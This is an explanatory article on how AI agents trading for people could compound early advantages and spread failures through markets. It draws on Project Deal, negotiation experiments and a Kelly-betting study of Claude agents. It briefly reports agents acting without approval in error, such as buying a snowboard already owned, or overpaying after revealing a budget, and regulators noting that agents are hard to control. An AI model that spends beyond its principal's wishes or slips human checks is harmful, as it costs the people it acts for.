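# How AI Agents in Markets Could Compound Early Advantages and Create Systemic Risk

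## AI agents in markets and the two risks in question

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by making offers or payments, without a person approving each step. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and plan in words, with ordinary software that keeps the model on task and connects it to websites, accounts and payment services. In a market, an agent buys, sells or trades for a principal, the person or firm it represents. The principal sets the goal, provides an endowment (the money and other assets a participant starts with) and keeps the gains or bears the losses.

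*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of two travellers who want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Each has an agent that deals with a third agent handling the booking. One traveller cares most about being near the beach, the other about public transport. Each traveller's agent also has access to that traveller's other pending requests, so the first traveller's agent can give up the booking in return for a payment from the second's, and put the money towards something its traveller wants more.

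People have long hired brokers and buyers to act for them in markets. Unlike with human brokers, one person or firm can run many AI agents at once, and the agents can deal with each other faster than anyone can follow. This creates two risks. First, an early lead in model quality, money, data or compute (the computing power used to train or run a model) could compound until latecomers cannot catch up. Second, many agents acting together, or depending on the same few suppliers, could turn a local failure into an economy-wide one.

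### What agents were doing by late 2026

OpenAI introduced personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to Plus subscribers in December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a typical errand in which the agent finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. The agent can also pay at checkout for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, though the user reviews and approves every purchase.

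Meta's agent, Muse, also dates from September 2026. It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises results such as selling a car for more or lowering a bill. These are Meta's descriptions of its own product, not measurements. Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. According to Stripe, more than a million businesses accept Link, and for any other shop Link issues a single-use card that covers only the approved purchase.

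In both products, the agent searches, compares and bargains by itself, but a person must approve the payment. The possible audience is large, since OpenAI alone has more than 100 million paying subscribers (RTTNews, *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation*, 2026). But most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to Sataua's *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026).

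Financial firms also use agents widely but give them little autonomy. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the two main British financial regulators, 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

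Those figures fit an earlier judgement by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system. In April 2026 the committee reported little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, the risk that a failure spreads until the market or financial system can no longer do its job (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Firms were mostly not using it to decide on loans or insurance, or in core trading. One key reason was that they found advanced systems too hard to interpret and predict, so the risks of using them for important decisions outweighed the gains.

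That is also why the committee expected the position to change, perhaps rapidly. Firms are holding back because of how they weigh the costs and benefits, and better technology could change the result. Many firms would probably change course at around the same time, since they can buy the same models. The committee also doubted that firms would take into account the harm to others, such as more payment fraud or markets more prone to sharp movements. A bank, for example, can gain from a faster agent even if the market becomes more fragile.

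The Bank of England sounded more worried by November. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted more sophisticated agents, recent incidents that showed how hard agents are to control individually or in groups, and deeper links between institutions through shared technologies and providers. Present arrangements also rely heavily on human approval, which may not last. In June the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden had said that a human check on every agent action is unlikely to be realistic (quoted in Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026).

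### When a lead feeds on itself

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues warn of the first risk, a feedback loop in which "economic advantage buys superior agentic capability, which in turn extracts further economic rents". Rents here are profits above what is needed to keep a participant in the market. Richer participants buy better agents, use them to earn rents, and spend those rents on even better agents.

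This argument has several steps, and the support for them is uneven. Price lists alone make it plausible that money buys better agents. Muse is free for most users but has paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. There is some experimental support for the claim that better agents get better deals. The DeepMind paper cites preliminary negotiation experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which the more capable assistants did better for their users, and Anthropic's Project Deal tests the same link. The whole argument depends on the last step, in which the winner turns the extra money into a wider lead, but this step is conjecture in the DeepMind paper.

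A level advantage is a fixed gain per transaction that does not by itself make later gains larger. A compounding advantage grows because its owner reinvests the gains. Suppose one agent earns 2 dollars more per deal than its rivals. If that edge stays fixed, it is worth 200 dollars after 100 deals and 1,000 dollars after 500. If the principal instead spends the gains on a better agent, and each deal raises the edge on the next one by 1%, the total is about 341 dollars after 100 deals and about 28,750 dollars after 500.

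Rivals improve too, however. If imitation and cheaper models wear the edge down by 3% per deal while reinvestment adds 1%, the edge shrinks by 2% each time and the total never passes 100 dollars, however long the trading goes on. With *e* for the edge, *k* for what reinvestment adds and *d* for what catching up takes away:

*e*(next deal) = (1 + *k* − *d*) × *e*(this deal)

The lead compounds only while *k* is greater than *d*. An experiment showing that a stronger model wins bargains measures *e* once, but it does not measure *k* or *d*.

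The number of deals also matters, and agents may make far more of them than human brokers do. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. If agents bargain thousands of times where people bargained once, even a small edge adds up. But if the edge per deal stays the same, the total gain grows only in proportion to the number of deals, unless the gains are reinvested, which can make the growth exponential.

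A leader can reinvest data as well as money. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a dominant firm uses its private data to build more capable agents, the agents improve its service, the better service attracts users, and the users generate more data. The paper suggests that smaller rivals may be unable to match this loop, but treats it as a possibility that no one has yet measured for agents.

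### Three ways to have more agent than someone else

The August 2026 version of *Agentic Inequality* distinguishes three sources of advantage. The first is availability, meaning whether a person or firm can use an agent at all. This depends on whether a provider offers one, whether the law permits it, and whether the user can afford it, speaks a language it supports and knows how to give it a task. For example, OpenAI offers Dots' payment feature only in the United States.

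The second is quality, which includes the underlying model's reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and databases, and disposition, which Sharp and colleagues use to mean behavioural tendencies such as aggressiveness in a negotiation. These can vary independently. Falling prices may give everyone access to a model that reasons well, while a few companies still control the connections to the tools and databases it needs to act.

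The third, quantity, is the number of agents a principal can run. Someone with a hundred agents can try a hundred approaches to a problem in parallel, which Sharp and colleagues compare to directing a workforce instead of owning a better tool. But when agents are very similar, their outputs overlap and the returns from adding more can fall sharply, whereas a varied group of modest agents may outperform a single stronger one.

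The same paper argues that agents could narrow gaps as well as widen them. If capable agents become cheap, a start-up could run operations that once needed a large staff, and a shopper's agent could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and haggle with a company's agent. Where extra quality brings diminishing returns, a cheap agent may be good enough for most purposes. How much agents narrow gaps probably depends on the task. An agent filling in a benefits form only has to get the form right, and its user loses nothing if a richer neighbour has a better agent. In a bargain over a fixed sum, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a cheap agent can improve every year and still get worse results against an expensive one that improves faster.

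### Why the walls around a market matter

The second worry is how failures spread. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy's origin is intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose, such as safe experiments, and emergent if it arises as a by-product of people adopting agents. Its permeability is how much events in the agent economy and the human economy outside it affect each other.

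An agent market's permeability determines who is hurt when it fails. Suppose agents that trade computing time all misjudge its value, and the market collapses. If they trade in special credits that nobody can exchange for money, the losses stay mostly with the credits. If they trade in dollars, sellers lose income, their principals sell other assets to raise cash or default on their own debts, and the losses reach people who have never used an agent. Economists call this contagion. The DeepMind paper cites the 2010 flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices amid automated trading, as a warning of what fast agents in a permeable market might do.

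Sealing off the agent economy completely would make it useless, because nobody could get value out of it. The paper instead proposes partial barriers, such as separate currencies with controlled exchange, and argues that these must be in place beforehand, since agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reacts. This is difficult because no single actor controls permeability. Every firm that connects its agents to ordinary money raises it a little, and a firm that holds back loses business without making the whole economy much safer. The paper therefore predicts that a large, permeable agent economy will emerge by default. If that economy were fully permeable, it would amount to agents taking part in the existing economy.

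Dots and Muse already do that, since they buy from ordinary shops with ordinary money. Stripe's single-use card is a small example of the kind of barrier the paper describes, because a tricked agent can lose at most the price of one approved purchase. The card would not help if a million agents made the same bad purchase at about the same time.

### Concentration, correlation and the independence of the two risks

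That last possibility involves correlation, the degree to which separate agents make the same choices or errors at the same time. It is easy to confuse with concentration, the degree to which a few firms, models or owners account for most activity. In the British survey, ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin. That figure measures concentration but does not show whether the systems would make the same errors at the same time.

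*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives conditions under which mistakes by shopping agents would not distort market prices. The market must be large enough that each buyer barely moves the price, and the mistakes must average zero and be independent of each other. To see why independence matters, suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge the value of a good, typically by 10%. If their errors are independent, the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel, and the typical error of the average is 0.1%. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of just 0.2, the typical error of the average is about 4.5%, and adding another million agents hardly reduces it.

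Concentration can produce correlation, most obviously through a monoculture, a market in which most agents run on the same model or a few similar ones and so may share blind spots. But either can occur without the other. One large firm could run agents with quite different strategies, and agents belonging to thousands of small owners could all react to the same news. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's committee considered the second situation in November 2026, in which agents at different institutions respond to similar information and could amplify price swings and strain liquidity. Liquidity is the ease of buying or selling quickly without moving the price much, and it would disappear if every agent tried to sell, because there would be no buyers.

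A compounding lead and a systemic failure are separate risks, and either can occur without the other. A wealthy principal's agents could pull steadily ahead for years in a calm market full of varied traders. That would be unfair, perhaps badly so, but the market would keep working. A market in which every participant has the same endowment and the same agent could still collapse, because all the agents could sell at once.

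Measures against one risk may make the other worse. Giving everyone the same good agent would narrow the gap in agent quality but, unless the designers took care, would also create a monoculture. Sharp and colleagues raise the related concern that governments guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. The DeepMind proposals also include equal budgets in auctions between agents, which address unequal endowments but would not stop the agents from making the same mistake.

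Compounding advantages can also create systemic risk. If one supplier's lead compounds until its rivals leave the market, most agents will run on that supplier's models, and a fault in those models will affect nearly everyone. This can happen only if the supplier stays ahead of imitators long enough to drive its rivals out, and if the agents built on its models are similar enough to fail together.

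## Anthropic's Project Deal: what a stronger model gains in a bargain

A lead can compound only if the better agent gains something on each deal. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a one-week market for used belongings in its San Francisco office to measure this gain. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is unusual among experiments with bargaining agents because the goods were real and people handed them over at the end.

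### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adding the value of what the person had sold and subtracting the value of what they had bought. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic used the answers to write standing instructions for that person's agent.

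The agents then traded on Slack, the company's chat system. A program gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and never went back to their principals for approval, and one agent bought its principal a snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People exchanged goods in only one market, an all-Opus one, and nobody knew which it was until they had answered a survey about all four. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

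Anthropic assigned the models at random, so keen hagglers could not skew the results by choosing the better model. The same people offered the same goods in every copy of the market, so Anthropic could compare each person and each item across copies.

### What Opus was worth

The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

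| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 points | 0.378 |

The average price across all four markets was $20.05, so the price effects were about 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers. Some individual gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and Haiku sold it for $35. Opus opened at $60 and let several interested buyers bid the price up, whereas Haiku opened at $40 and then lowered its price.

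The best-supported result is that Opus agents made more deals. The price effects are slightly less certain because only completed deals have prices, and the agents chose which deals to pursue. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may overstate what Opus agents gained by bargaining if they were also better at finding good opportunities. The estimated effect on an item's chance of selling falls just short of statistical significance, so there may be no effect.

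When a buyer and a seller both upgrade from Haiku to Opus, neither gains much from the other, because the advantage comes from having a better agent than the other side. An Opus seller raises the price of an item by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, so the two upgrades together raise it by only about 23 cents.

Instructions to bargain hard made little difference. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive tactics. These participants' goods sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found a gap of only about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell.

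These results come from one firm's staff, who were unusually comfortable with AI. They were also trading with colleagues they would meet when they handed over the goods, and for that reason one participant asked his agent not to haggle. Half the goods sold for $12 or less. Opus 4.5 was the best Claude model a year ago, and the gap between today's strongest and smallest models could be wider or narrower.

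### Why the losers did not notice

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06, both very close to the midpoint of 4.

Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. A split at least this uneven would often occur by chance (p = 0.345). But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for a significant result, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference.

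Anthropic did not design the experiment to explain this, but one likely reason is that the sums were small. The real market produced between five and six deals per person, so a disadvantage of about $2.50 a deal adds up to roughly $14. People probably cared more about whether they liked the things they ended up with than about $14. The bundles also contained different items, which makes them hard to compare on price.

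Ordinary customers would find it even harder to notice that their agent had got them a worse deal. Participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, but someone who sells a bike through an agent sees only one price. If that price is above their minimum, the sale looks like a success, and they never find out that another agent would have got $27 more.

Dissatisfied customers normally move to a better supplier, and suppliers improve to keep them. But a person who cannot see that an agent is costing them 12% has no reason to switch, and the agent's provider has little reason to make it bargain better. Nobody in Project Deal could change agents, so the experiment does not show whether people would switch if they could. If they don't, the gap between people with stronger and weaker agents closes more slowly.

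The winners did not notice much either. This works against compounding, because someone who cannot tell that Opus is earning them money has no reason to pay for the next upgrade. But a large company that makes thousands of purchases a year can divide them at random between two models and compare the prices, much as Anthropic did. A household with a dozen purchases cannot learn much that way, so firms may be able to detect an advantage that their customers cannot.

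### Simulated deals over phones, cars and houses

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested more models on more expensive goods, though without real people or real sales. They collected retail prices for 100 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate, and had a language model estimate the wholesale costs. They gave the seller's agent both figures, and the buyer's agent only the retail price and a budget, which ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Nine models bargained with one another over 50 of the products, each as both buyer and seller, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

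Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weak agent by replacing DeepSeek-R1, their strong model, with a weaker model on one side of the bargain at a time. The comparison covers 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Weaker model | Extra paid when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | Lower price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2% | 7.6% |
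| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

(Zhu and colleagues print 2.09% for Qwen2.5-7B as a buyer, but the average payments they report give 2.2%.)

The buyers' losses are much smaller than the 12% in Project Deal. This may be partly because every agent here knew the retail price, whereas nobody knows the proper price of a broken folding bike. A low percentage can still be a lot of money, since 2% of a $30,000 car is $600.

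Sellers lost more, and the table understates their loss because it shows only the fall in price, while sellers still have to cover their costs. When the buyer was DeepSeek-R1, a DeepSeek-R1 seller gave an average discount of 6% off retail and a GPT-3.5 seller gave 17%. If an item retails at $100 and costs the seller $80, the larger discount cuts the profit from about $14 to less than $3.

In the same experiments, richer users were at a disadvantage because agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, often accepting an offer as soon as it was within budget. Average discounts varied by budget level, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and the smallest. Some weaker agents told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the list price. Others ignored the budget. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that had $500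 to spend on an iPhone and agreed to pay $900.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a newer study, suggests that the gains from better models taper off and that better models are not always better at winning. It covers 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6% and the strongest never did, so nearly all of the improvement was between the weakest and middle groups. The remaining edge was small between OpenAI's models. A GPT-5.2 buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller got 37.9% of the gains from trade, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% against the same seller model.

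Across companies, more capable models did not always bargain better. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable by other measures, yet as a seller it kept only 27% of the gains against the best models from the other two companies, while Google's best kept 48%. Some models seem to concede more than others, so a principal who pays for the most capable model may get a poor bargainer.

### The person who writes the instructions

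*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, varied the people instead of the model. Each participant wrote one playbook for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent, and the agents negotiated over a used Toyota Camry. If they failed to agree, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus that rose with their agents' share, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting.

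*Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Imas, reports that 73% of the variation in outcomes depended on who wrote the instructions. If the model alone had determined the outcomes, everyone's results would have been similar apart from random variation. According to the talk's slides, participants' measured characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and the text of their prompts explained 63%. Better models made "not much of a difference".

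Delegating to agents also made even splits less common. When people bargained with each other directly, they agreed on an even split more often than on any other division. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports even splits in 35% of deals between people and 14% of deals between agents, although eLLMo sells simulated customers and uses the study to promote them.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. This seems to contradict Project Deal, where the model mattered and the instructions did not, and Anthropic notes the tension. But the two experiments tested different things. Anthropic's participants answered interview questions and Anthropic produced the prompts, so even a clumsy writer got a competent prompt. Anthropic also looked only at whether people had asked their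 agents to be aggressive, which may help in one way and hurt in another. MIT Sloan reports that in a separate negotiation contest, warmth helped agents reach deals and dominance helped them claim a larger share.

If that explanation is right, providers could remove much of the advantage of machine fluency by interviewing users instead of asking them to write instructions. A lead based on such a skill would be easier to erode than one based on an expensive model.

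### Whether a language model is the best negotiator

The experiments so far compare language models with each other. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared them with other kinds of software in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers bargained over a price, and a matching procedure then paired them, so an agent could agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival with a better offer.

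One of their strongest programs, OPT2, contains no language model. It fits a line to the other side's offers, uses it to estimate what price the other side would accept next, and calculates which offer has the highest expected value. Another, ML2, learned to imitate OPT2's offers. The researchers put nine language models, ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), into small markets with these two programs. The language models did significantly worse than the programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. As a carrier, OPT2 earned an average of $64 above the route's reference price, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost $113.

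The best of the nine, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, was nearly an exception to the pattern. As a shipper it made an average profit of $1,264, more than any of the programs it faced, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers tested only open models small enough to run on one workstation, with a single prompt, and one large model failed mainly because it kept exceeding a 90-second time limit on that machine. They also work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 would do.

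The OPT2 results do show that a program can bargain well over a single number on an ordinary computer, and a rival could copy its method. But OPT2 cannot read a description of a broken bike or work out which of 500 listed items somebody might want, as the agents in Project Deal had to. An agent could use a language model for those tasks and leave the price to a program like OPT2. A lead in language models would then be worth less in bargaining than Project Deal suggests.

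### From a 12% edge to a compounding one

Suppose a household spends $3,000 a year on things it can bargain over, such as second-hand furniture, repairs and building work, and its agent has the 12% edge that Opus buyers had in Project Deal. The household saves $360 a year, or $3,600 over ten years. This is a level advantage, because the saving is the same each year. The household can earn interest on the money it saves, but that money doesn't help it get a better price in its next bargain.

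At $20 a month, the price of Muse's cheaper paid plan, the better agent costs $240 a year, so the household keeps $120 of the $360 it saves. It would break even at $2,000 of bargained spending. If the edge is only the 2% that Zhu and colleagues found for the weakest buyers, the household saves $60, which is $180 less than the plan costs.

For the edge to compound, several other things would have to be true, and Project Deal tested none of them:

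- The principal has to reinvest the gains in a wider edge, which makes little sense for this household. Spending the whole $360 on a further upgrade every year would pay only if the edge rose from 12% to more than 24%. For a firm that buys $300 million of supplies a year, a single extra percentage point is worth $3 million, so large buyers have far more reason to reinvest.
- A more expensive agent has to keep winning more. Sharp and colleagues point out that providers usually charge more for each unit of text a more capable model handles, and that complex tasks use more text. If the gains taper off as they did for Liang and Xu, the cost of the next upgrade will soon exceed what it brings in.
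- The other side has to be slow to catch up. It may well be, if it does not know that it is losing.
- The amount at stake has to grow with past gains, unless the edge itself keeps widening. A household does not buy more bikes because the last one was cheap, whereas a bettor or a trader can put last week's winnings into this week's positions.

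## A betting market of AI agents: how an information lead becomes a wealth lead

If a bettor knows slightly more than everyone else and bets the winnings on the next race, the same small edge applies to a larger sum each time, so the lead compounds even if the edge never improves. Betting is convenient for studying this because an exact formula gives the value of extra knowledge.

### How a betting pool divides the money

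Bets on the Kentucky Derby go into a parimutuel pool, where bettors wager against each other rather than against the house (Fortune, 2026). The track takes a fee from the pool, and those who backed the winner share the rest in proportion to their stakes. Nobody sets the odds in advance, and a horse that attracts a lot of money pays little if it wins.

Suppose Ann and Bob each bring $100 to a race between two horses, Red and Blue, at a track that charges no fee. Ann bets $80 on Red and $20 on Blue, while Bob bets $50 on each. The pool holds $200, of which $130 is on Red. If Red wins, every dollar on Red pays $1.54, so Ann leaves with $123 and Bob with $77.

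When there is no fee, a cautious bettor can hold money back by betting it on both horses in proportion to each one's share of the pool. That money comes back whichever horse wins.

### What a private wire is worth

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire before the betting closes. The teams are evenly matched, and he can bet at even money. If the wire is always right, he bets all his money and doubles it each time.

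If the wire is right only 90% of the time, betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but that average comes from the rare cases where the wire is right every time and the gambler makes an enormous fortune. A gambler who keeps betting everything will eventually go broke. Kelly's gambler instead bets a fixed fraction of his wealth. His wealth grows fastest in the long run if that fraction equals the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, which here is 80%. A win then multiplies his wealth by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2.

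To find the growth rate, Kelly took logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition:

0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368

Over many bets, the gambler's wealth therefore grows by a factor of about *e*^0.368, or 1.44, per bet. Kelly's main result is that the growth rate, 0.368 here, equals the amount of information the wire carries. Information is used in Claude Shannon's sense, the amount by which a message reduces uncertainty, and is measured here in nats. Learning the result of a fair coin toss for certain provides 0.693 nats, a report that is right 90% of the time provides 0.368, and one right 75% of the time provides 0.131.

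An information lead compounds only if the winnings are reinvested. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. Even with a perfect wire, he gains only a dollar a week and is $40 ahead after 40 weeks. If he could reinvest, a single dollar would in theory become about a trillion over the same period, though he would run out of people to bet against long before then.

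### Why the odds cancel

In a pool, the odds depend on what everybody else does, which seems to make it hard to predict who gets rich. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, avoid the problem by comparing two bettors instead of following each one alone. Let *a* be the fraction of Ann's wealth that she put on the winning horse, *b* the fraction of Bob's, and *D* the payout per dollar. After the race:

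Ann's wealth = her old wealth × *a* × *D*

Bob's wealth = his old wealth × *b* × *D*

Ann's wealth ÷ Bob's wealth = old ratio × *a* ÷ *b*

Both receive the same *D*, so it cancels. In the example, the ratio after Red wins is 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6. If a third bettor puts $1,000 on Red, the payout falls to $1.06 per dollar, and Ann and Bob leave with $85 and $53. Both have lost money, but the ratio is still 1.6.

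The next step connects the stakes to information. Kelly showed that in a pool without a fee, a bettor's wealth grows fastest if she divides all of it among the horses according to their chances of winning, whatever the odds. Suppose Red really has an 80% chance and Ann knows it, while Bob knows nothing and splits his money evenly. When Red wins, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's is multiplied by 1.6, and when Blue wins it is multiplied by 0.4. The average of the logarithms is

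0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.193 nats

which is exactly how much Ann's knowledge reduces the uncertainty about the race. Bob has no information, so the gap between their growth rates equals the gap between what they know. The same algebra works for any two bettors who correctly work out the chances from what they have seen and bet accordingly:

growth of A − growth of B = information of A − information of B

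This gap law describes long-run averages, so Ann can fall behind after a few bad races. It also assumes that both bettors judge their information correctly. If they misjudge it, the one whose beliefs are closer to the true chances still pulls ahead, so a bettor with a mediocre forecast can win everything if all the others are worse. Easley and colleagues point out that a bettor who repeatedly puts nothing on a possible outcome will lose everything when it happens, and then has no money left to bet.

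### Forty rounds between Claude agents

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested the gap law on agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Before running the tests, Qian published the predictions and how closely the results had to match them.

In the first test, the agents received partial information about three coin tosses and gave a probability for each of the eight possible results. Qian then calculated how the agents would have done if they had bet against each other using those probabilities. Across four arrangements of who knew what, the growth gap stayed within 0.046 nats of the information gap, just inside the limit of 0.05. Because the law holds by algebra when agents state exactly the right probabilities, the test mainly shows that Claude could turn simple clues into nearly correct probabilities.

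Qian ran a 40-round market five times, with three agents choosing their own bets. The agents watched the same coin toss through sensors of different quality. In each round, each agent saw its sensor reading, its wealth and the previous round's odds, and divided its money among the possible results. The last column of the table shows what the gap law predicts if the agents start with equal wealth.

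| Sensor | Information per round | Gap to the clean sensor | Predicted wealth ratio after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.693 nats | none | 1 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.368 nats | 0.325 nats | about 440,000 to 1 |
| Wrong 25% of the time | 0.131 nats | 0.562 nats | about 6 billion to 1 |

The figure for the 10% sensor is 40 × 0.325 = 13, and *e*^13 is about 440,000. In all five runs, the agent with the clean sensor finished with at least 99.9% of the money. In four runs, the better informed of the other two agents came second, and in the fifth those two tied at zero.

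With no new money coming in, an agent that starts with a third of the pool can at most triple its wealth, so a ratio of 440,000 to 1 does not mean that the winner became 440,000 times richer. Once it owns nearly the whole pool, the odds match its own beliefs and the other agents have almost nothing left for it to win.

These results match the direction of the gap law but are weak evidence of its size, because a gap of only about 0.17 nats would also have given the leader 99.9% after 40 rounds. Overly bold betting could also explain the results. Qian describes some of the betting as all-in, and an agent that stakes everything on a sensor with a 10% error rate has a 98.5% chance of at least one wrong reading in 40 rounds. The noisy agents could therefore have lost everything even if they would have survived much longer with Kelly's fractions.

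### The clones that ended up unequal

One of Qian's predictions failed. Qian expected two agents with the same model and the same information to finish with equal wealth, to within 10%, in at least four of five runs. They did so in only two. In two others, their shares were 75% and 25% in one run and 37.5% and 62.5% in the other. Qian could not score the fifth run because in one round nobody bet on the winning result, so the pool had no one to pay.

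Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can bet differently on the same information. Qian's explanation is that with all-in bets, one such difference can eliminate a clone for good. This can't fully explain the unequal runs, because the poorer clone still had money in both. But a smaller chance difference in wealth would also last, because under the gap law the clones' wealth grows at the same rate from then on, so the ratio between them stays the same. A lead can therefore persist for a long time even if its owner has neither better information nor a better agent.

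Copies also add little to what a group knows. In the first test, two agents that saw the same toss together provided 0.693 nats of information, no more than one of them alone, while two that saw different tosses provided 1.386. Qian also gave two agents clues that were useless separately but revealed the result when combined. Claude extracted 90% of the available information when it saw both clues.

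This is one small study by an independent researcher, with one model and a budget of less than $140. The market charged no fee, and no agent could enter or leave. In the first attempt, the program could read only 36% of the agents' bets and replaced the rest with even bets. Those replacements alone determined who got rich. Qian fixed the instructions and ran the market again.

### When the other side also knows a lot

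To profit in a betting market, an agent has to know more than the odds already reflect, and by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this, using real bookmakers' odds from the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The margin was about 5.3%. The agents had decades of match results and detailed player statistics, could write and run their own forecasting programs, and received new results after every matchday.

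Every model lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8% of its starting money, and only three of the 25 runs ended in profit. The agents had to place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny, so an agent that recognised it had no edge could have kept nearly all its money. Most of them evidently overestimated what they knew. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers on sports prediction and betting did not help. Newer models may do better, but these results show that beating professional oddsmakers is much harder than beating two agents with broken sensors.

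Kelly's formula can include a fee, and if the fee is high enough, the optimal bet is zero. At a racetrack, a high fee also protects less informed bettors, who stop losing money to better-informed ones when they stay away.

Some professional groups, known as computer-assisted bettors, make money from the pools by using algorithms to choose and place their bets. In Daily Racing Form (2026), Pat Cummings of the National Racing Alliance estimates that up to two dozen of these groups probably account for 25% to 35% of all the money bet on American racing. That is a large share for so few bettors, but far below the 99.9% in Qian's market. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Cummings's estimate measures bets and Qian's figure measures wealth.

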